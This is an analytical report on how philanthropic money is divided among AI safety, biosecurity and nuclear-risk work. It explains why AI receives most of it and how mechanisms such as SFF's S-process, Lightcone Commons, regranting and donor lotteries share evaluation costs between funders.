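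In June 2021, the year of Buterin's gift, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $25 million programme to reduce existential risk. The programme's title covered every such risk, but the doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships FLI has offered since then are in technical AI safety. FLI turned to nuclear weapons in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with a $3 million programme on the effects of nuclear war. That programme made ten grants, according to FLI's *Grantmaking work*.

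FLI then returned to AI, with an emphasis on politics and society. In 2024 it announced 16 grants for using AI safely to solve specific global problems and offered fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China. It also invited proposals that year on how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands, a call that led to 13 grants. FLI has also invited projects from religious groups on the race to build AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Archives*, which run to July 2026, list no second nuclear call.

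Applicants had little influence on these changes. FLI's staff chose the subject, which determined who could apply. FLI does not accept unsolicited requests, so a nuclear researcher with a good idea in 2024 had no call for proposals to apply to.

### MacArthur's exit from nuclear work

Until recently, nuclear risk had its own large donor, the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades when it began a more ambitious programme in 2015. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* calls this programme a "Big Bet", the foundation's term for a time-limited programme that aims for large-scale change.

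The foundation targeted weapons-usable material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Countries had cut their arsenals from about 70,000 weapons at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000 in 2015, but they had not cut their stocks of this material to match. The remaining material could fuel tens of thousands more weapons. The foundation wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and broad commitment to a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. It paid for policy research, unofficial talks between rival countries and the training of experts.

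The consultancy ORS Impact followed the programme from late 2017. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports its results, using data gathered between May 2019 and June 2020. By then the programme had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million. According to the MacArthur Foundation's summary, recipients had produced many credible policy proposals, kept experts from rival governments talking and contributed to small steps by individual countries. But the number of nuclear weapons had hardly changed, and the system of treaties and institutions was considerably weaker than in 2015. The evaluators concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" from the programme to achieving its goals by the dates it had set.

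The evaluators measured progress towards goals that depended on the American, Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments, among others, and they attributed part of the decline to weaker American leadership. They could not measure how much worse matters would have been without the grants. The foundation also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as a verdict on its grantees or on nuclear work in general. A funder could reasonably conclude that six years of grants are unlikely to produce a treaty when the main powers are hostile to one another. The evaluation is less relevant to cheaper and more modest aims, such as keeping a crisis hotline working.

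MacArthur had planned to review each Big Bet at its midpoint, according to Valerie Chang, a managing director, in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. At the end of 2020, it decided to stop funding nuclear security. It then spent about $30 million on 52 closing grants, which supported core organisations, newcomers to the field and research that challenged deterrence theory. The last payments were due at the end of 2023.

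MacArthur had supplied about $15 million a year, nearly a third of all private nuclear funding. Toma expected a smaller net loss because Longview Philanthropy had announced a nuclear programme of about $10 million a year. On those numbers, annual funding would fall by about $5 million after 2023, to $42 million. Toma had worked for a network of peace and security donors and was openly appealing for more money, but the estimate is based on the network's grant data and the two funders' own plans.

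The total also doesn't show which organisations lose funding. MacArthur gave to several that had few other large donors, and a new funder with a different strategy might not support them. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", since experts who leave for other work may never come back. There is less evidence about what happened afterwards, but a consortium of nuclear funders has since issued joint calls for proposals, so the other donors did not all leave the field when MacArthur did.

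MacArthur's exit explains part of the shortage of nuclear-risk funding but little of the gap with AI. If the foundation had kept giving $15 million a year, its grants would equal about 1.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

### Do higher estimates of AI risk explain the gap?

Many donors think AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, and the estimates in the previous section broadly support that view. But spending on AI has grown greatly. If AI spending in the invented example were $1 billion instead of $400 million, AI's marginal value would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. Biotechnology's would remain 0.22, about twice as high, so a small funder using Ord's estimates should then prefer biotechnology.

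Those estimates still put nuclear work last, at 0.025, but the tournament's forecasts lead to a very different conclusion. If AI receives 25 times as much money as nuclear risk, AI's weight must be more than 25 times as large to justify the next dollar. The tournament's ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk was about 5 to 1, and no more than 13.5 to 1 even assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2070. A funder who accepts those ratios and thinks the two problems are equally tractable should give the next dollar to nuclear work.

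Funders who still choose AI therefore need another reason, and many cite timing. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants writes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing rapid progress, AI systems that write software on their own and the revenue of the leading companies. If so, money for AI safety will be much less useful after that. Nuclear risk has lasted for eighty years and will probably still exist in ten, so a donor can more easily postpone nuclear grants. The argument is weaker during a nuclear crisis, and donors who wait will not be able to fund experts who have since left the field.

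Coefficient Giving expects new donors, which is another reason to move quickly, because organisations need time to grow before they can use such money well. This supports building up AI safety groups now. The same argument would apply to nuclear groups if anyone expected the new donors to care about nuclear war.

Timing doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because some donors preferred AI before they had much reason to hurry. FLI made its first 34 AI grants in 2015, when few researchers expected human-level AI within a decade.

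### Donors from the technology industry

The main private donors to AI safety, such as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin, made their money in software or cryptocurrency. The main donors to work on nuclear risk used to be older institutions such as MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which a steel magnate founded in 1911. People who have built software companies can follow an argument about AI and know researchers who will make it to them in person, but few of them know any arms-control negotiators.

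Tallinn's own list of priorities fits this account, as it includes certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and safety controls built into chips. SFF's choice of evaluators fits it too. Nine of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 agreed to be named, and all nine work mainly on AI. A biosecurity or nuclear group had to persuade people whose expertise lay elsewhere and who could judge competing AI proposals with much more confidence.

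Someone who knows a technology well may worry about it because of what they know, or may overrate its importance because they work with it every day. Both would lead to the same grants, so it is hard to tell which is the reason. Some donors whose money came from technology also fund work on other risks. FLI, whose money came mostly from cryptocurrency, paid for nuclear research in 2022, and Coefficient Giving, whose money came mainly from Facebook, has increased its biosecurity budget at least fivefold since 2024. A technology background seems to explain why donors noticed AI early better than it explains how they divide their money now.

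### Who applies, and what their work costs

A funder can only pay for projects that exist. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that SFF's earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk and to work on disasters in general, though it covers those rounds less closely. Many former recipients have since moved mainly or entirely into AI. Some no doubt changed their minds about the risks, but they also had an obvious financial reason. The next round then receives fewer nuclear applications, and a funder who looks only at applications may conclude that nuclear work has little to offer.

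SFF's entry rules don't seem to explain why nuclear risk gets so little. An applicant needs a small advance, called a Speculation Grant, to get a full evaluation, and more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. But that figure excludes groups that SFF turned away at the start, and nobody can count the nuclear groups that never applied because they expected to be rejected.

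AI safety work is also expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages recipients to request bigger budgets for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. It granted $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. This was its largest AI safety grant up to then, and roughly equal to all it had given to biosecurity so far that year. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

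A nuclear policy institute needs offices, analysts and plane tickets, so it would struggle to spend money at this rate. The split in dollars therefore exaggerates the split in people. If an AI researcher costs three times as much as a nuclear analyst, including computing power, a budget ratio of 25 to 1 pays for a ratio of about 8 to 1 in staff. (The threefold difference is invented, to show the size of the effect.)

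Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it achieves. In a week, a grantmaker can move far more money through one large AI grant than through a dozen small grants for nuclear research. Small funders face less of this pressure, so a $300,000 proposal that is too small to interest a large funder may be the best use of their money.

### Government spending

Toma puts the American government's spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion a year, more than a thousand times what private donors spend on nuclear risk. A donor could conclude that nuclear risk is the least neglected of the three areas.

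But most of that money pays for the weapons and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. Some of this spending may lower the risk of war by deterring attack, and some may raise the risk. The American government also spent more than $2 billion a year in the early 2020s on securing nuclear material and preventing proliferation, which is closer to what donors mean by reducing risk. Counting that $2 billion makes nuclear work look much less neglected than it does from Toma's figure of $47 million. But the government money does not pay for independent criticism of nuclear policy, and Toma argues that governments that could start a nuclear war need that check on their plans.

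In biotechnology, public spending seems to influence what donors fund more than how much they give. Governments pay for vaccines, diagnostic tests and disease surveillance. Coefficient Giving has put diagnostics, genetic early-warning systems and broad-spectrum medicines outside its core priorities for 2026. It prefers to fund stockpiles of reusable masks, cheap ways to clean indoor air, defences against misuse of AI, and work on mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Governments have spent much less on most of these. The measures that Coefficient Giving now ranks lower include two that Ord praised, waste water sequencing and germicidal ultraviolet light.

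Government spending alone does not seem to deter donors, since Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget grew fivefold even though governments also fund biosecurity. It better explains the shortage of nuclear grants, because donors who want to change nuclear policy must influence the governments that own the weapons. MacArthur's experience suggests that this is difficult.

### Dangerous biological information

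A biosecurity group that convincingly describes a weakness in society's defences may also help an attacker, a problem that most AI and nuclear groups face less often. The group may therefore not want to put its best argument into an application that many strangers will read. SFF, for example, tells applicants that its advisers, affiliates and anyone else it enlists as an evaluator may see what they submit.

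This probably discourages some applications, but Coefficient Giving has still run an open call. Applicants first submitted at most 500 words, and staff later asked for details from those they wanted to pursue. Much of the work on the list, such as designing better masks, is also safe to discuss because it would be of little use to a terrorist. Secrecy may distort the statistics more than the funding, because donors may leave sensitive grants out of public lists. Some AI grants are also unlisted, so AI's measured share could be too high or too low.

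### Do a few donors decide what the field studies?

The critics' most basic objection is to how existential risk is defined. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In a later book version (2024), they identify a dominant "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value rather than by human extinction. It rests on three views that most people do not hold: that value can be added up across people, that humanity should transform itself through technology, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They add that this approach suits wealthy people who themselves contribute to the risks.

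Their argument applies directly to the nuclear budget. In the invented example, the funder moved the entire $5 million to nuclear work after deciding to care about disasters from which humanity would recover, without learning anything new about missiles or soot. If a handful of donors share a moral view that gives such disasters little weight, the field will neglect nuclear war even if everyone's forecasts are accurate. Nobody asks the people who would suffer in that war, who might well choose differently.

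Cremer and Kemp want broader participation in such decisions. One objection is that committees and public votes tend to reject strange ideas, while private donors can back a neglected cause before it is popular. AI safety would almost certainly have lost a public vote in 2015. This is a good reason to let some donors act alone, but a weak reason to let donors who share a single moral outlook control most of the money. A funder could test broader participation cheaply by letting a citizens' assembly, briefed by the funder's staff, divide a small part of its budget.

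Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, makes the more political charge that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism provides much of the money for groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She has mapped hundreds of these groups. She names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried as the main donors and puts their combined spending on AI risk at more than $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy, by far the largest source in her account, objected.

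Critics are right that AI safety funding is concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the roughly $540 million that the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Its forecasts for 2026 imply that this share will fall to a little over half, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expanding. These figures are rough and count some money twice. New funders also do not always mean new donors. Lightcone Commons, which expects to give $20 million in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

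However, groups that share donors do not necessarily share a programme. Much of the money pays for technical research that an opponent of regulation could also support, and the recipients disagree about whether companies should stop building more powerful systems. Berger, who joined the largest funder more than a decade ago to research global health, was at first somewhat sceptical of its focus on AI, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He now argues that philanthropy can act before regulators do, the news site TNW reports.

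The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has gone further than most funders in changing who makes the decisions. In 2024 it added two panels with their own Recommenders, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The Freedom Track covers ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to help people with little power. In 2025, Freedom Recommenders directed $14 million, more than three times the top of their planned range, while Fairness Recommenders directed $1.8 million, just below the bottom of theirs.

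The Fairness and Freedom Tracks broadened the range of opinion about AI but did little for other subjects. The Main Track proposed 97 per cent of the $2.25 million for SecureDNA and SecureBio, and the Fairness Track proposed none of it. Many of the largest Freedom Track awards went to established AI safety groups. This is to be expected, since both panels were founded on questions about AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three theme rounds in 2026 extend beyond AI to climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but not to nuclear risk or pandemics. The fund says it wants to support work that its earlier rounds may have passed over, and each round has evaluators who know the subject. All three announcements also discuss AI. The money still comes from one donor, Tallinn, although new people help decide how to spend it.

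*Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates Anthropic and other AI companies on safety. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI, including on its ratings method. The article accepts that three downgrades make simple favouritism unlikely, but argues that in medicine such ties would have to be disclosed whatever the ratings were. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* with Schiff, so some of the academic writing about these donors comes from people they support.

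Tallinn's stated priorities, speed limits and off-switches, conflict with his financial interest because they would probably cost Anthropic money. That is some reassurance about his motives, but disclosure would still help readers of the ratings judge for themselves.

Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, were Main Track Recommenders in the 2025 round, which recommended $1.6 million for their institute. The published figures are reassuring because the Main Track proposed only $46,000 of that sum. The Freedom Track, on which neither man sat, proposed the rest. People outside SFF can check this because both men agreed to be named, but they can't check for conflicts among the three of the twelve Recommenders who did not agree.

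## How do small funders share judgement and split costs?

A funder choosing among proposals in AI, biotechnology and nuclear work needs people who can judge each field. If a specialist costs $150,000 a year, three would cost $450,000, which is 9 per cent of a $5 million budget and 45 per cent of a $1 million one.

A funder without specialists either turns away work it cannot judge or takes a chance on it. Scott Alexander, who runs a grants programme through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that he refused some good ideas because he and his evaluators could not examine them closely enough. In 2024 he took a chance and announced $20,000 for drones that hunt mosquitoes, although his evaluators knew too little about drones to fully check the inventor's calculations.

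Small funders can hire evaluators jointly or follow the recommendations of someone else's evaluators. They also need to know what other funders plan to pay for, because a good project may not need their money.

### Displacement and the waiting problem

Displacement happens when one funder's grant causes another funder to give less to the same project. Suppose a laboratory needs $1 million and a large funder is ready to pay all of it. If a small funder gives $400,000, the large funder cuts its grant to $600,000, and the laboratory's budget stays the same. The small funder has in effect given $400,000 to the large one, which will spend it on the next project on its list.

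A small funder rarely knows for certain what the large one would have done. If p is the chance that the large funder would have paid, then

value of the grant = (1 − p) × value of this project + p × value of the large funder's next project

If the small funder scores the project at 10 and the large funder's next project at 4, and puts p, the chance that the large funder would otherwise pay for the first project, at 70 per cent, the grant is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4, or 5.8. A project that scores 7 is a better choice if nobody else would pay for it. This calculation favours obscure projects, but some projects have no other funder because several have looked at them and found a fault.

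Displacement also gives donors a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that donors want to be last, because a donor who lets others pay has more left for the causes that only it supports. Investors, by contrast, want to be early because each dollar then buys more of the company.

Suppose two funders have $400,000 each, and each scores the benefit of a shared $400,000 project at 6. Each also has a favourite project that the other considers worthless. A funder would get a benefit of 4 from spending $400,000 on its own favourite, or 2 from spending $200,000.

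| What happens | Benefit to funder A | Benefit to funder B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for the shared project alone | 6 | 10 |
| They split the cost | 8 | 8 |
| Both hold out, and the project fails | 4 | 4 |

Each funder does best if the other pays, but would rather pay alone than let the project fail. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The more stubborn funder avoids paying, and the project may go months without money while each waits for the other. If the funders scored the project at only 3, neither would pay for it alone, although splitting the cost would give each of them 5 instead of 4.

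Funders can solve both versions of the problem by splitting the cost, but they first have to find out what the others want and agree on a rule for setting each funder's share.

### The S-process step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) built the S-process to combine the judgement of several evaluators, and sometimes the money of several funders. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the S stands for simulation, because participants use software that simulates how their opinions would turn into grants. A round takes six to eight months.

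To enter a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant round, an applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant, an advance that guarantees a place in the round. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators who approve these grants and gives them budgets. Most successful applicants receive the money within a month of approval, and SFF later repays the Speculator's budget. A Recommender can admit an application that has no Speculation Grant, but this is rare.

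If the round's recommendation is larger than the advance, SFF pays the difference. If it is smaller, the applicant keeps the whole advance, so Speculators influence how much applicants receive as well as who enters the round. In late 2023, a training programme for AI safety researchers received a Speculation Grant of $885,000, while recommendations for it from the S-process and Lightspeed Grants, which ran at the same time, totalled about $346,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Across the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that advances exceeded recommendations by about $0.6 million.

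Recommenders then read the applications. The 2026 main round has six recommenders for the Main Track and three each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. They must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they evaluate only some in full.

For each applicant they evaluate, Recommenders draw a curve that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. In the 2021 version of the software, they set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. Without a bend, the value falls in a straight line, so if an applicant could use at most $200,000, the dollar after the first $100,000 does half as much good as the first.

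The funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much it values following each one's advice and how quickly that value falls as that Recommender directs more money. In 2021 the largest amount directed by any Recommender was about twice the smallest.

The software then hands out the money in small amounts ($1,000 each in 2021), with the Recommenders taking turns. On each turn, the software gives the next amount to whichever applicant that Recommender most values funding, given what the applicant has already received. In 2021, Recommenders could also hold money back for a later round.

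Everyone sees the simulated grants, votes on which disagreements to discuss, and revises the curves. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting, but the funder can still adjust the amounts or make grants that the process did not recommend. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round had finished, whereas the Recommenders' curves produced $223,000.

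### An example with two Recommenders and three applicants

In a hypothetical example, a funder gives two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, $150,000 each to direct. They agree that each of three applicants could use up to $200,000 and that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, but they disagree about the value of the first dollar.

| Applicant | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar |
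|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | 12 | 8 |
| Mask project | 8 | 4 |
| Emergency food project | 0 | 12 |

To keep the example short, the software allocates $50,000 at a time. Each $50,000 an applicant receives lowers the value of giving them more by a quarter of its starting level.

| Turn | Recommender | Recipient of $50,000 | Value to that Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | AI laboratory | 12 |
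| 2 | Ben | Emergency food project | 12 |
| 3 | Ana | AI laboratory | 9 |
| 4 | Ben | Emergency food project | 9 |
| 5 | Ana | Mask project | 8 |
| 6 | Ben | Emergency food project | 6 |

The food project gets $150,000, more than either of the other projects, although Ana thinks it is worthless. It would get nothing if grants needed a majority. It would still get $150,000 if Ana thought it was harmful, because her curve only determines where her own share goes.

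The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants to fund projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, which helps unusual ideas. But this approach helps good and bad ideas equally. Suppose six Recommenders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly getting excited about it. The chance that at least one does is 47 per cent, while the chance that four or more do is about 0.1 per cent. The risk that one person's mistake gets a harmful project funded is known as the unilateralist's curse. The same percentages apply to an excellent project if only one Recommender in ten would see its merits.

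Whether the rule is good therefore depends on what a bad grant could do. A funder can accept many failures for the sake of a few unusual successes if the failures only waste money, but has good reason to want a second opinion and a veto if a grant might publicise a way to make a pathogen more dangerous.

The S-process also allows a mild form of the waiting problem. Ben likes the AI laboratory but pays nothing towards it, because Ana has already given it $100,000. If Ana pretended to think the laboratory worthless, Ben would spend his last turn on it, and she could put all her money into masks. The laboratory would get $50,000, the mask project $150,000 and the food project $100,000. Ana's benefit, added up over the steps using her true values, would rise from 29 to 30. The gain is small, but she would also have taken $50,000 from the food project, which she dislikes.

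### Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was one of six Recommenders in a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million. He noticed many chances to game the process, but thought the other Recommenders tried to report their honest views instead. In his view, anyone who exploited the rules too openly risked losing influence over the money and not being invited back.

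He was more worried about the incentives for applicants, particularly the reward for asking for more. In the worked example, suppose the AI laboratory persuades both Recommenders that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, while their values for its first dollar stay the same. Its curve now falls half as fast, so on her last turn Ana values the laboratory's next dollar at 9 and the mask project's at 8. The laboratory ends up with $150,000 and the mask project with nothing. Recommenders could correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they did not correct enough.

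Applicants also did better if they explained their impact in a way Recommenders found familiar, such as by promising policy papers on AI or more influence for people already in the field. Ambitious projects that would probably fail were harder to defend. Knowing insiders helped too, because Recommenders had little time and relied on what they or their friends already thought of a group. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after a few hours of investigation, usually by one person. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, though SFF has no formal tie to that movement and Mowshowitz doesn't belong to it.

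This is one participant's view, and he already objected strongly to how effective altruists distribute money. But the reward for claiming a large capacity follows from the mathematics of the curves.

In 2021 the Recommenders also voted unanimously to drop a rule that let any one of them keep a grant off the public list, though not stop it, by objecting. They did so partly because people might have read a lack of objection as approval. By 2023 SFF had a milder rule, under which an asterisk on the public list marked any grant that a Recommender wished to disown. Nobody used the asterisk in the second round that year.

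Mowshowitz has since taken part in three more rounds. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that the core of the process is the same, apart from a preliminary stage that screens applications. But in 2021 the Recommenders had more money than they could place well, so an applicant mostly had to be better than nothing. In 2026 he would gladly have directed far more than the round had to give, so applicants now compete much more directly.

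The workload has grown as well. SFF expects about 30 hours from each Recommender, and over 200 applications passed the first screening in 2026. Divided equally, that is nine minutes per application, without allowing for meetings. Mowshowitz spent more time than expected, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was breaking down under the load. AI tools helped, but he saw many easy improvements that nobody had made. Overloaded evaluators probably rely even more on reputation, so the advantage of knowing insiders may have grown since 2021.

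### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, opened a version of it to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) sets out the rules.

Donors can see every application and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money. They can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or bring their own evaluator. Habryka suggests that donors spend about ten hours if they have to decide which evaluators to trust, two or three if they bring one they trust, and 50 if they want to pick projects directly. Other participants can see the evaluations, but applicants and the public can't, and evaluators can restrict who sees their written reasons.

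When several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project in full, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. If the smaller donor wants the project to have only $200,000, they split the first $200,000 three to one and the larger donor covers the rest. The larger donor then pays $350,000 and the smaller one $50,000.

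Donors pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 2 percentage points going to the evaluators and 3 to the platform. The fee on the $400,000 project is $20,000. A donor giving $5 million would pay $250,000 before the discount for large donors, which is a little over half the cost of the three specialists described at the start of this section. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The fee pays for serious work, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting donors, who may prefer confident arguments to accurate ones.

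The rule removes the advantage of paying last, because donors' shares don't depend on the order in which they arrive. A donor can still save money by hiding its interest. If the smaller donor in the example claims not to want the project, the larger one pays all $400,000. The platform makes this harder by letting participants see one another's priorities by default. Whenever one donor changes its plans, the others may change theirs, and the round closes only when everyone approves. A donor who then fails to pay within two months loses access to all later rounds.

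Habryka dropped several of SFF's requirements. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, and individuals can apply without finding a charity to receive the money. Evaluators can skip meetings and ignore applications outside their field. Nobody can veto a grant, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

Funding rounds are scheduled every three months. For urgent cases, donors can give trusted people budgets to spend immediately. If one of these people advances $10,000 to a project, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in the next round refills that person's budget. Habryka's eventual goal is for most successful applicants to get some money within two weeks.

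Before the first round, he expected donors to give $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, which gave other donors a strong reason not to hold back. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each. Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply about three-fifths of the expected money.

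Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants. Judging by the donors' records, AI was likely to receive the most money. Tallinn and both funds give mainly to AI, and Habryka guessed that the smaller donors would also favour it.

The platform does less to supply expertise across AI, biotechnology and nuclear topics. At the launch, Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round, including himself, but did not describe any of them as a specialist in biosecurity or nuclear weapons. A donor interested in those subjects could bring a specialist, who could then advise other donors. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, biosecurity applicants can leave sensitive details out of the application and ask evaluators to contact them privately.

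Several participants have more than one role. Habryka runs the platform, chooses most of the evaluators and is one himself. Caleb Parikh is an evaluator and leads both of the funds that planned to give $2 million. Mowshowitz, who praises the platform, earns fees as an evaluator. These roles are public, but a donor who follows three evaluators may get fewer than three independent opinions.

Small specialist funds have begun to use Lightcone Commons instead of building their own platforms. The Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the research organisation Ought, takes applications there, and these also enter the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) plans to use the platform for very small grants from a fund for research on AI systems that accept correction. Lightcone Commons has also imported applications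 from the Long-Term Future Fund and from Manifund, a website for funding projects, which saves applicants from writing the same proposal several times.

### Matching pledges, regranting, pooled funds and donor lotteries

Small funders have simpler ways to share costs or decisions, none of which needs special software.

| Method | Cost of choosing projects | Speed | Who decides | Who takes the blame for a bad grant |
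|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pledge | Low for outside donors who trust the pledger's choice | Slow, because the charity must find other donors | The pledger, then each outside donor | The pledger and the outside donors |
| Regranting | Low for the donor, who only has to choose people | Days or weeks | One person for each grant | The regrantor, and the donor who chose that person |
| Pooled fund | Managers' time, shared among all donors | About a month at the Long-Term Future Fund | A small committee | The managers as a group |
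| Donor lottery | One donor's research instead of everyone's | Slow, because the winner starts after the draw | The winner | The winner |

A matching pledge discourages donors from waiting. If Tallinn promises a charity two dollars for every dollar from outside, up to a limit, then each matchable dollar a donor holds back costs the charity three dollars. SFF also hopes that matching will make charities less dependent on SFF.

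The outside donor's true effect depends on what happens to unclaimed matching money. If Tallinn would have given it to the same charity anyway, the match adds nothing. If he would have spent it on other projects, the donor has moved two dollars from those projects to this one, which helps only if this one is better. A match also can't influence donors who don't know about it, such as one who gave Lightcone Infrastructure $100,000 and learned only later that SFF would match part of it. Lightcone Commons has no special rules for matching, and Habryka tells evaluators to treat a possible match as ordinary evidence about how much good a grant would do.

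Regranting suits projects that need a quick decision from someone who knows the work. Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors. It lists $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, all from one regrantor, Joel Becker. Four regrantors gave a combined $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure. As in the S-process, a single enthusiast can fund a project, but on Manifund there are no colleagues who have read the same application and might object. Becker publishes his reasons under his own name, so a donor can check his record before giving him a larger budget. SFF's Recommenders can stay anonymous, which may make it easier to back a risky project but makes it harder for outsiders to learn whose judgement is good.

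A pooled fund can handle many small grants. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the fund paid out $12.2 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, about $37,000 each, with a median response time of 29 days. An S-process round takes at least six times as long from start to finish, though Speculation Grants arrive sooner. The Long-Term Future Fund is faster, but its donors give up control over individual grants. They also can't check every grant, because 52 recipients asked for no public report on theirs.

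Governments and companies also pool money, on a larger scale. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has £27 million from several governments, companies and charitable funds. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the project's first call attracted more than 800 applications, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A small funder that joins such a pool gets expert reviewers it could not afford alone, but its partners may include a company whose products the research may criticise.

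Pools also depend on their administrators. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw decides which of them will direct all of it. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to the amount contributed. If twenty donors put in $50,000 each, the pot is $1 million and each has a 5 per cent chance of directing it, so each still directs $50,000 on average. But only the winner has to do the research. If choosing projects well takes 50 hours, Habryka's figure for a donor who works without evaluators, the group spends 50 hours instead of 1,000. The winner could also justify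 spending 200 hours or hiring a specialist.

Diminishing returns are hardly a worry with a $1 million pot, because the winner can spread it over several projects. Donors also don't have to agree about AI, biotechnology or nuclear risk before joining. A donor who cares only about nuclear war has the same chance of winning per dollar as everyone else, and can spend the whole pot on that topic if they win. The drawback is that the winner decides where the other nineteen donors' money goes, which some people find hard to accept even when the odds are fair.

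## How is a request for proposals run, and can reviewers pick the best?

A funder that has found good evaluators, or has won a donor lottery, still needs projects to choose from. The quickest way to find them is to invite groups whose earlier work it already knows. This also spares other groups from spending a week on an application that has no chance. But the funder may never hear from an engineer who has a better mask design and doesn't know anyone in the field.

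An open request for proposals can reach that engineer. It can also change what people work on, because researchers learn that money is available for a subject before they choose their next project. An open call makes most sense when a funder suspects there are good applicants it doesn't know about. If only three laboratories in the world could do the work, contacting them directly takes less effort.

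*Reforming competitive global public health funding*, a commentary on how health organisations compete for grants, warns that some calls for proposals look open but in practice favour groups that already hold funding. Newcomers then write proposals that have little chance of success and can rarely be reused.

### Choosing a subject and its breadth

In January 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York invited projects on a narrow subject, how AI, cyber, space and quantum technologies affect nuclear risk. It gave priority to three gaps in knowledge: how these technologies change deterrence, how they make crises more or less dangerous, and whether they help or hinder arms control (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025).

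Carnegie also leads the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, whose members include Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. The consortium announced commitments of about $10 million in April 2025. Its first call, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), covered five areas, including crisis communication and training young experts, and was open to people with no experience in nuclear policy.

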